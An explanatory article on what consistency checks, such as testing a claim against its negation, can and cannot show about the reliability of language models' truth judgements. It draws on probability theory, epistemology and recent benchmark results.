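# Consistency checks on language models' truth judgements as evidence of reliability

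## What are consistency and reliability in a model's truth judgements?

A consistency check tests whether a language model's answers to logically related questions contradict each other. The simplest check uses a claim and its negation. For example, an examiner asks the model whether it is true that an albatross is an organism, then asks in a separate conversation whether it is true that an albatross is not an organism. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so a model that answers "true" to both has contradicted itself. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMa-2 70b, which Meta released in 2023, did this.

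This negation check is useful because the examiner doesn't need to know the right answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. A set of claims can therefore be tested for consistency without knowing whether any of them is true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general method on the same idea to prepare for models that may one day outperform every available expert. In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. An examiner with no opinion about football can still tell that the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong,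 though the examiner cannot tell which. Fluri and colleagues applied the method to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, where people struggle to judge whether a single answer is right.

Users, however, want to know whether they can rely on a model's judgements, which is a different question from whether those judgements are consistent. A model could pass every negation check and be wrong about every claim. How much evidence of reliability a pass provides depends on several concepts that people easily confuse, partly because different fields use the same words for different things.

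### Four ways to read a judgement

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pre-training, its developer feeds it the opening of a passage and slightly adjusts its internal numbers so that it would give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. After enough repetitions over a large part of the internet, the model can continue almost any text fluently. A second phase, fine-tuning, makes it conversational, often by having people rate its answers and shifting the model towards the ones they rate highly. Neither phase, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe them, has truth as its goal. They argue that a model may still track the truth, because doing so helps it predict text and earn high ratings.

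A truth judgement is a model's verdict that a statement is true or false, or the probability it gives to the statement. A readout is the way an examiner gets this judgement from the model. In the simplest readout, the written verdict, the model writes "true" or "false", perhaps after some reasoning, and the examiner records the word. The examiner can also ask the model for a stated probability.

Before a model writes its answer, it computes a probability for each word that could come next. An examiner with access to these next-word probabilities can compare the one for "yes" with the one for "no". They differ from the statement likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the exact words of the statement as a piece of text. A false statement can have a high likelihood, for example because it is a popular saying.

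A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model. It takes the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a statement, and returns a verdict on the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a sentence.

Two ways of reading the same model's judgements can give very different results. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 pairs of statements, one stating that a label applied to a text and the other that it did not. When judged by its next-word probabilities, the model answered "no" to both statements in 196 pairs. When asked to state its probabilities, it did so in only 10 pairs, and its more common error was to lean towards "yes" on both, which happened in 47.

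It is not settled which of these numbers deserves more trust. Studies comparing stated and next-word probabilities have reached opposite conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. For strong models, there is some evidence in favour of the stated probability. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 different responses to each case in three domains, including probabilities, bets and plain decisions. They then tried to predict some of the responses from the others, using a single hidden number per case. This worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones, and the stated probability was a fairly good measure of the hidden number.

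### The logical relations

Consistency is the agreement of a model's judgements with the logical relations between the statements. Each relation has a form for verdicts and a form for probabilities. Write P(p) for the probability that the model gives to a statement p. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten conditions on probabilities, and most checks in use rest on a handful of transformations:

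- Negation: p and not-p must receive opposite verdicts, and P(p) + P(not-p) = 1.
- Double negation: "it is not the case that cats are not mammals" must receive the same verdict and the same probability as "cats are mammals".
- Conjunction: "p and q" is true only if both parts are. P(p and q) cannot exceed the smaller of P(p) and P(q), and it cannot fall below P(p) + P(q) − 1, or below zero.
- Disjunction: "p or q" is true if at least one part is. P(p or q) must be at least the larger of P(p) and P(q), and at most their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater.
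- Entailment: if q must be true whenever p is, a model that accepts p must accept q, and P(p) ≤ P(q).
- Paraphrase: two wordings of one claim must receive the same verdict and the same probability.

If P(p) is 0.7 and P(q) is 0.6, for instance, P(p and q) can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and P(p or q) anywhere from 0.7 to 1. The two must add up to 1.3, since P(p and q) + P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q). Negation is much stricter because P(p) alone fixes P(not-p), which is one reason so much testing uses it.

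Coherence is consistency among probabilities, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. A model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.6 is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1. The sum's distance from 1, here 0.3, is the obvious measure of incoherence, but it can hide a large disagreement about the odds. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 are both off by 0.1, yet in the second pair, 0.89 implies odds of about 8 to 1 on rain and 0.01 implies 99 to 1. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the two forecasts. By their formula, the second pair is more than five times as bad as the first.

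All this assumes that the examiner has a true negation, which can be difficult to write in ordinary English. "All swans are white" and "no swans are white" can both be false, so the second does not negate the first. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, avoided this problem by inventing 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each. In one, a token is either red or blue, so "the token is blue" negates "the token is red" without the word "not". Li and colleagues kept the word but asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", which can sound like a leading question.

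### Asking the same question again

Most models choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can draw different answers. Repeatability is giving the same answer each time the question is asked. Logical consistency means that answers to different questions don't contradict each other, and a model can have either property without the other. A model that answers "true" to everything is repeatable but contradicts itself whenever it is asked about both a claim and its negation. Imel and Qi imagine the opposite case, a model that reports a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, for a claim and likewise for its negation. Its reports average 0.5 for each, which is coherent, but the sum of a single pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average.

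*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the questions even at "temperature 0", the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still change an answer, and so can an unannounced update to the model.

An examiner therefore has to know how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next before calling a mismatch a contradiction. Li and colleagues measured this variation for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, by asking it every question twice. Random variation alone would have made its paired probabilities miss a sum of 1 by about 0.013. They missed by 0.064, so random variation does not explain most of the gap. Sensitivity to wording could also contribute, and Li and colleagues did not control for it. Imel and Qi controlled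 for it in three small open models and found that turning a claim into its complement produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the change from a same-meaning paraphrase.

Researchers use "consistency" and "reliability" in different ways. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" to mean repeatability and count it as one dimension of reliability. Psychologists who design tests use "reliability" to mean the consistency and precision of scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that this is necessary but not sufficient for a test to measure what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy, for example, is highly reliable in this sense. Someone who has to act on a model's verdict needs reliability in a stronger sense, meaning a low rate of wrong judgements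 over a stated range of claims and conditions of use.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is the share of judgements that are right. The table describes four imaginary models, each of which judges 100 claims and their negations.

| Imaginary model | Answers right | Pairs with opposite verdicts | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an outdated textbook: wrong about 40 claims and about the negations of the same 40 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
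| Wrong about 5 claims and about the negations of 5 others | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Answers "true" to everything | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Has a 90% chance of being right on each question, each time | 90% | 82% | 82% |

The textbook model never contradicts itself but is wrong about two claims in five. The second model contradicts itself on one claim in ten but is far more accurate. Choosing between them by the consistency column alone would mean picking the less accurate model. The fourth model's contradictions come entirely from chance, so a majority vote over repeated answers would remove most of them, but it would not help the other three models.

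Real models show both patterns. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and altered versions of them, including rewordings, reordered options and negations. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the versions. Gu and Chen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of their plain logic questions correctly, but it got a question and all four of its logical variants right only 60.3% of the time. Gu and Chen call the second figure consistency, but it measures both consistency and accuracy, since a set counts only if every answer in it is correct. Scoring it therefore requires an answer key, which a pure consistency check does not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise finds that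 performance drops well below ordinary accuracy when only consistently correct answers count.

The gap between consistent and correct answers is harder to see when there is no answer key. Economists have long asked people what they would pay for goods that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers, and they judge the replies by their consistency: support should fall as the price rises, and more of the good should be worth at least as much as less. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models such a survey. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every consistency test that Alexander and Kling could score, but the two models' valuations were about four and six times the human averages. The models may be right and the people wrong, but the tests cannot settle this. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they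 are correct.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% should be true. Measuring calibration requires known outcomes for many claims, whereas a model's answers to a single claim and its negation can show incoherence. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every negation check, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If half the claims are true, it is also perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true claims from the false ones. A model can also be well calibrated on positively worded questions and still give incoherent answers when those questions are negated.

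Honesty is reporting what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy, since a model can honestly report a mistaken belief or state a falsehood while its own belief is correct. Measuring honesty therefore requires establishing what the model believes. Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times without any pressure to lie and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the model has a belief, and they compare that belief with the facts separately. A negation check cannot establish honesty, since a model that told the same lie in both conversations would pass.

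### Reliable about what, and how reliable?

Anyone who calls a model reliable has to specify the range of subjects, the way of asking and the error rate that the user can tolerate.

Gu and Chen's results for GPT-5.4 show why the range matters. Raising the model's reasoning effort from none to high left its overall score, the share of question sets it got entirely right, at 86.6%. But its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, mostly because it kept answering that the matter "cannot be determined". The way of asking includes the readout, the wording and settings such as reasoning effort. The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B differ enough that a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

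The tolerable error rate depends on the stakes. One wrong verdict in twenty may be acceptable to a publisher sorting an archive, but not to a pharmacist. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and they note that a less capable system can be highly reliable under the conditions it is meant to work in. A usable claim about a language model might be that, when asked in English for a written verdict on whether two drugs from a given list interact, it is wrong less than once in a thousand times. Consistent next-word probabilities on an unrelated subject, such as albatrosses, are very weak evidence for that claim.

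## What follows logically from passing or failing a check?

A failed negation check proves that one of the two answers is wrong, but after a pass, both answers could be right or both could be wrong. A pass is therefore at most evidence of reliability, and its strength depends on facts that the check does not measure.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a consistent pair contains either none or two. If a share c of the pairs in a test are contradictory, the error rate over all the answers is between c/2 and 1 − c/2. In the test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs, so at least 196 of its 960 next-word answers, about 20%, were wrong, and at most about 80% were. If a model never contradicts itself, c is 0 and its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

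Contradictory probabilities also prove an error. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.6, its two errors must add up to at least 0.3, whatever the correct probabilities are. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied this reasoning to questions with a hidden step. Each model gave the probability of an event directly and, in separate conversations, the probabilities from which it can be derived, such as the chance that a news source is careful and the chance that its claim is true if the source is careful or if it isn't. If the direct and derived answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But answers that agree can both be wrong, because they can miss the truth by the same amount in the same direction.

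### How many wrong answers pass?

If a model judges n logically unrelated claims, such as one about the capital of Mongolia, one about the boiling point of ethanol and one about who wrote *Middlemarch*, along with their negations, it can label the 2n statements "true" or "false" in 2^(2n) ways. Negation checks eliminate all but 2^n of these assignments, because the verdict on each claim fixes the verdict on its negation. Only one of the remaining assignments is entirely correct. With 10 claims, 1,024 assignments pass every check, and with 100 claims about 1.3 × 10^30 do. For each assignment that passes, the one that reverses all its verdicts also passes, so the average accuracy of the passing assignments is 50%, the same as the average before the checks.

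A model that tossed a coin for every answer would pass 100 negation checks with a probability of 1 in 2^100, so a perfect score is overwhelming evidence that the model isn't guessing answer by answer. But a perfect score doesn't show which of the consistent assignments the model follows. Training does not pick an assignment at random, so there may be good reasons to expect the right one, or something close to it, but those reasons have to come from outside the check.

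In the extreme case, a model judges every true claim false and every false claim true, yet passes every negation check. A check on conjunctions can expose it. "Lisbon is in Portugal" is true and "Oslo is in Sweden" is false, so the model rejects the claim about Lisbon but accepts the false conjunction "Lisbon is in Portugal and Oslo is in Sweden", which is a contradiction. This works only when one part is true and the other false, because otherwise the model's answers are consistent. A check on entailment can also expose the model, but only when a false claim entails a true one. For example, the model accepts "Lisbon is in Spain" but rejects "Lisbon is in Europe", which follows from it.

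A model can pass all these checks if it reverses only the basic claims and then reasons flawlessly from them. If it holds that Lisbon is not in Portugal and that Oslo is in Sweden, it correctly infers that "Lisbon is in Portugal and Oslo is in Sweden" is false. Every assignment of truth values to n basic claims extends in exactly one way to their negations, conjunctions and disjunctions, so checks on these compounds rule out none of the 2^n assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) defines a state of the world, relative to a list of propositions, as a consistent assignment of truth values to them. Consistency checks can therefore show that a model describes a possible state of the world, but not that this state is the actual one.

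Logical connections between the basic claims reduce the number of consistent ways to label them true or false. An example is a set of ten claims about one city: that it has more than 1 million inhabitants, more than 2 million, and so on up to 10 million. Each claim entails the one before it, so only 11 of the 1,024 possible assignments are consistent. A consistent model places the population in one of eleven bands, but the checks don't show whether it is the right band. Consistency guarantees truth only where logic alone determines the answer, as it does for "either it is raining or it is not".

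### What agreement is worth

Counting assignments does not show how probable it is that an answer is right after a pass. That depends on how often the model errs and on whether its errors come together. Suppose that a judge is wrong about 20% of claims and about 20% of their negations. Write e for this error rate and ρ for the correlation between the two errors. If ρ is 0, an error on the claim makes an error on the negation neither more nor less likely. If ρ is 1, the two errors always coincide. For a randomly chosen pair, the definition of correlation gives:

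- P(both answers right) = (1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)
- P(both answers wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)
- P(exactly one wrong) = 2(1 − ρ)e(1 − e)

The pair passes the check if both answers are right or both are wrong, so

P(right | pass) = [(1 − e)² + ρe(1 − e)] / [(1 − e)² + e² + 2ρe(1 − e)].

With e = 0.2 and independent errors, this is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72/0.84, or about 86%. If the errors always coincide, it is 80%, the same as before the check.

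A likelihood ratio expresses the same result as the strength of a piece of evidence. Before the check, the odds that the judge's answer to the claim is right are (1 − e)/e, or 4 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by

LR = [1 − e + ρe] / [e + ρ(1 − e)].

When a model's answers to a claim and its negation are consistent, the odds that its answer to the claim is right are multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of consistent answers if the answer to the claim is right, divided by the probability of consistent answers if it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1.

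| Correlation of errors | Pairs that pass | Chance of being right after a pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (errors never coincide) | 60% | 100% | unlimited |
| 0 (independent) | 68% | 94% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 1.5 |
| 1 (errors always coincide) | 100% | 80% | 1 |

All four judges in the table are equally accurate, but the more often a judge passes, the less likely its passing answers are to be correct. The top row could describe a judge that errs only by saying "true" when in doubt. Such a judge is wrong about a claim only if the claim is false, and wrong about its negation only if the claim is true, so it never gets both wrong. It contradicts itself on 40% of pairs and judges both statements correctly in the 60% that it passes.

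An examiner without an answer key sees only the pass rate, which does not determine the error rate. A pass rate of 84% fits a judge that errs 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.5 between its errors, one that errs 9% of the time with independent errors, and one that errs 50% of the time with a correlation of 0.68. At an error rate of 50%, a pass gives no evidence about whether the answer is right, because the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the correlation. Above 50%, a pass makes the answer less likely to be right. If a judge errs 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a pass lowers the chance that its answer is right from 40% to 31%.

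### Witnesses and newspapers

Philosophers have long debated whether beliefs can justify each other by fitting together. They call this fit "coherence", meaning that claims support or agree with each other, not that they obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the modern debate to a 1946 passage by C. I. Lewis about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis argued that although each report may be weak evidence, their agreement makes the story highly probable, because false witnesses could have told any of a very large number of stories and would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

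A simple calculation supports Lewis's argument. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and two witnesses each answer it correctly only 10% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the 99 wrong answers. If they agree, the chance that they are right is 55%. Agreement is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because two witnesses who are both wrong must give the same answer. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the second witness is to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For witnesses who err independently 20% of the time, it is 396 with 100 possible answers and 4 with two. A negation check is therefore close to the weakest form of Lewis's argument, even when the argument's assumptions hold.

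Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an opposite example, in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. The copies agree, but they would also agree if the report were false. They correspond to the bottom row of the table, where errors always coincide.

Lewis's argument therefore needs independent reports, and he thought it also needs each report to have at least slight credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would support their story even if each report had no credibility by itself. If BonJour were right, an examiner could establish a model's reliability from consistency alone, without first showing that the model does better than chance.

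Later philosophers settled a precise version of the dispute. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. The premises are:

- Independence: once the truth or falsity of A is given, the first report makes no difference to the probability of the second. So P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and likewise if A is false.
- No initial credibility: either report by itself leaves the probability of A where it was. So P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A).

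BonJour needs P(A | E₁, E₂) to be greater than P(A). Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that this cannot happen, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged must be equally likely whether A is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Because the reports are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. Two ratios of 1 give a product of 1, so the reports together still leave the probability of A unchanged. If each report has a ratio above 1, the product is larger than either ratio, and agreement raises the probability of A more than either report would alone.

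Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by their fit with other beliefs, have replied by rejecting the premises. Huemer came to think that the 1997 argument had defined them wrongly. On his later definition, a report lacks credibility if it adds no support for a claim once the other witness has failed to confirm it, and reports that lack credibility in this sense can support a claim when they agree. But even the judge who is right 80% of the time can lack credibility on this definition, because its contradictory answers cancel each other out. The definition therefore doesn't help an examiner who needs to know whether a model is better than a coin toss. Ted Poston argues that the proof depends on its probabilistic framework and does not apply to theories in which beliefs support each other by explaining one another. Paul Thagard's theory is the best-known example, but it gives reports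 of observations some acceptability of their own, so it does not try to get justification from fit alone either.

### The impossibility results

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, even when witnesses are independent and somewhat credible, no measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true. Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three propositions, where the first set is more probable at one level of witness reliability and the second is more probable at another. A measure of fit depends only on the content of the reports, so it must rank the two sets the same way at both levels and is wrong at one of them.

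Olsson's theorem concerns two witnesses who say the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. To illustrate the problem with a police line-up, suppose each witness has a 20% chance of having recognised the culprit and otherwise picks someone at random. If both pick the same person from a line-up of 100, the chance that they are right is 87%. With a line-up of ten it is 58%, and with two it is 69%. On one well-known measure, agreement on one person out of ten is a better fit than agreement on one out of two because it is more surprising, but in this example it is less likely to be correct.

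Some philosophers accept these theorems and defend a weaker link between fit and truth. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, better fit usually went with higher probability on almost all the established measures. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed that, in one standard case, better fit on some measures makes the witnesses more likely to be reliable, and whether a source is reliable is close to what an examiner of a language model wants to know. Schubert later proved that this does not hold in general for any measure. Other philosophers reply that the theorems compare sets that differ in too many other respects. But holding more and more things equal could end up making the link true by definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism.

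For language models, the theorems matter most when somebody ranks models by a consistency score. The ranking may often match the order of accuracy, but neither logic nor probability theory guarantees this. There is a stronger case for treating inconsistency as a reason for doubt. Olsson, one of coherentism's leading critics, agrees that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

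### Are a model's two answers like two witnesses?

Asking the two questions in separate conversations prevents one answer from directly influencing the other, but the errors are independent only if, given the truth of the claim, nothing else makes them more likely to occur together. The same trained network produces both answers, so if it has stored the wrong capital for a country, it will accept the false claim and reject the true negation. Mistakes that many people repeat in the training data are an obvious source of such errors. The consistently wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues found in finance suggest that shared errors are common.

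Other errors are closer to independent. A model may overlook the word "not", or random sampling may produce an unlikely word, but such a slip on one question does not make a slip on the other much more likely. Negation checks catch many of these slips but few mistaken beliefs. As models get better at reading and reasoning, slips should become rarer, and mistaken beliefs will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Passing the check would then add less to an answer's credibility, although the answer would be more credible before the check.

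On yes-or-no questions, a model with equal error rates on true and false claims has initial credibility if it is right more than half the time about claims of the relevant kind. Current models clearly meet this condition on many subjects, such as Gu and Chen's plain logic questions, but finding this out requires an answer key. Nobody has evidence that a model does better than a coin toss on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so its consistency on that question is no reason to believe its answer. On a subject where most people are mistaken, a model could even be right less than half the time. Evidence of credibility has to come from an anchor, a set of claims whose truth is known independently of the model, together with reasons to think that the other claims are similar. This evidence is hardest to obtain where experts cannot already check the answers, which is where consistency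 checks would be most useful.

### Sure losses and guaranteed improvements

There are two classic arguments that probabilities ought to be coherent in the mathematical sense. One appeals to betting. Suppose a person gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.6, and treats these as fair prices for bets. They will pay a bookmaker 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they have spent $1.30 to receive $1. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the bookmaker could buy the tickets from them instead and again profit in either case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct one against anybody whose betting prices violate the basic laws of probability. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that,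 with suitable restrictions on the bets, nobody can construct one against coherent prices.

Bets based on a coherent model's probabilities can still lose money. If a model gives a false statement a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.01, no set of bets priced at those probabilities loses money in every possible state of the world, but a user who pays 99 cents for a $1 ticket on the false statement loses all of it. Philosophers also dispute what the sure-loss argument shows about rationality. Alan Hájek points out that prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if the bets go the other way, and calls the result a "Czech Book". Strict coherence can also demand too much, because it requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth. Somebody who cannot tell whether a long formula is a logical truth may reasonably give it 0.5, and would still pass a negation check by giving its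 negation 0.5 as well.

The other argument uses accuracy instead of money. The Brier score penalises a probability by the square of its distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. A probability of 0.7 therefore receives a penalty of 0.09 if the statement is true and 0.49 if it is false. A forecast's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for its statements. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every possible state of the world, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. The theorem holds for every continuous "proper" scoring rule, including the Brier score. A rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their actual probabilities.

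| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Coherent? | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | no | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | yes | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | yes | 0.020 | 1.620 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | yes | 1.620 | 0.020 |

Taking 0.15 off each of the two incoherent probabilities lowers the penalty by 0.045 whatever the weather, but this guaranteed gain is small compared with the differences between coherent forecasts. If it stays dry, the incoherent forecast in the top row has less than half the penalty of the coherent forecast of 0.90 and 0.10. The theorem guarantees only that, for each incoherent forecast, at least one coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible state. It can't be used to choose between coherent forecasts, since none of them has a lower penalty than another in every possible state.

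In the geometry behind the theorem, Predd and colleagues use Bruno de Finetti's result that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible truth assignments. This connects the theorem to the counting argument, because for n unrelated claims and their negations, all 2^n consistent assignments are themselves coherent forecasts, made up of ones and zeros. The one that matches the truth has a penalty of zero, and the one that reverses all its values has the largest penalty any forecast can have.

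Making a forecast coherent can also make a correct probability wrong. In an example by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, a person knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.6. Under the Brier score, every forecast that is sure to beat this one changes the probability of heads. If a model gave the same answers, an examiner might repair them by averaging the 0.7 for heads with the 0.4 implied by the answer for tails, which gives 0.55. The total penalty would fall, but the probability of heads would be further from the known chance. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly list accuracy and coherence as separate requirements for saying that something inside a language model works like a belief.

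### A test where consistency establishes much

Computer scientists have a consistency test that comes much closer to proving correctness. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed ways to test a program by comparing its answers with each other. The usual alternative is to compare them with another program's answers. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that this can fail badly because both programs are likely to share common programming mistakes.

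Their best-known test concerns linear functions. In its simplest form, a program takes a string of n zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all strings x and y. Each linear function has a fixed set of positions and returns 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. To test a program, the examiner picks x and y at random, runs it on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds for the outputs.

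Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if the program differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of the inputs, each round of the test fails with a probability of at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. A program that differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing 90 rounds, which take 270 questions whether the strings have 20 positions or 2,000. For strings of 20 positions, a program that keeps passing is very probably close to one of about a million linear functions, out of 2^1,048,576 possible functions.

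The proof treats the program's answers as votes. For any string x, each string y gives one vote, f(y) + f(x − y), for the value of f(x). If the program rarely fails the test, more than two thirds of the votes agree for every x. The notes show that the winning values form an exactly linear function, and that the program agrees with this function on most inputs. Each answer therefore has to fit with many others, about a million for strings of 20 positions, whereas in a negation check it has to fit with only one.

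Even this test does not show that the program computes the function its user wanted. A program that always returns 0 passes every round, because the function that is 0 everywhere is linear. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) gives one test for whether a program multiplies whole numbers by some constant, and another for whether it multiplies by a particular constant. The first takes the constant from the program's own answers, so a program that multiplies by 7 when it should multiply by 6 will pass. The second also uses a product that the examiner can work out independently, the constant times a power of two, which in binary takes only a shift of the digits. If the program is exactly linear, one such value determines all its other answers. Warmbrand describes a similar addition for programs that compute the remainder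 of x after division by R. A program that returns the remainder of 2x passes the linearity test, but it fails a further check that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the output.

Linear functions also provide the independence that Lewis's witnesses need. To find the value at a particular string, the examiner can split it at random into two strings, ask the program about each and add the answers. Each part on its own is a random string, so a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs gets both parts right at least 90% of the time, however bad it is at the original question. The examiner can make an error as unlikely as they like by repeating this with new random splits and taking the majority answer. The claim "Lisbon is in Portugal" can't be split this way. Its negation and paraphrases are all about Lisbon, so a model with a mistaken belief about where Lisbon is can get every one of them wrong. Knowing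 the truth about Lisbon also doesn't settle the boiling point of ethanol, so checking n unrelated claims takes n known answers, whereas one known value can be enough to fix a whole multiplication table.

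## How is consistency tested by asking the model, and how consistent are current models?

In negation checks, researchers ask a model about both a statement and its negation. Recent models contradict themselves on anywhere from almost none of these pairs to about 40% of them. Much of this variation comes from how researchers word the questions and interpret the answers.

Early models handled negation badly. Kassner and Schütze found in 2020 that language models were about as likely to produce the false negation of a fact as the fact itself, and Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones. In 2025, however, *Negation* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues) found that larger models did better. It gave nine open models a short text and two statements that differed only in a negation, and asked whether each statement followed from the text.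 Larger models were more consistent, giving the two statements opposite verdicts more often. The smallest version of Llama 3 did so for 49% to 81% of pairs, depending on the language and the source of the texts, and the largest did so for 79% to 95%.

### Writing the pairs

The two statements in a pair have to be exact opposites, and software that inserts "not" doesn't guarantee this. Vrabcová and colleagues used a program that turned "There is no one running" into "There isn't no one running", which they changed to "There is someone running" when they checked every English sentence by hand. Machine translation also added errors. A sentence about a man who isn't eating "pb and j" became a sentence about ice cream with soy beans in Ukrainian, although the version without the negation didn't have this error.

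A pair can also fail because the text doesn't settle the question. The caption "A man is eating" implies neither that he is eating a sandwich nor that he isn't, so a model is right to answer "no" when asked whether each follows. Vrabcová and colleagues removed all such cases.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". Some of the prompts ask questions that the premise doesn't settle. One type states that Savir might be at the party and asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The expected answer is "no", because something can be possible without being probable. The negated version asks whether it is false that his coming is probable, and the expected answer is "yes". But the premise doesn't establish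 that it is false, since Savir may be very likely to come. Anyone who takes the questions to be about what the premise establishes can reasonably answer "no" to both.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the expected answer to 87% of the affirmative questions about invalid inferences but only 25% of the negated ones. The wording of the questions probably caused some of these apparent errors. Asking "Is it valid to conclude...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude...?" avoids the problem, because every inference is either valid or invalid. Gemma 4 31B answered almost all of these questions correctly, but the average model did worse with this wording than with "true" and "false".

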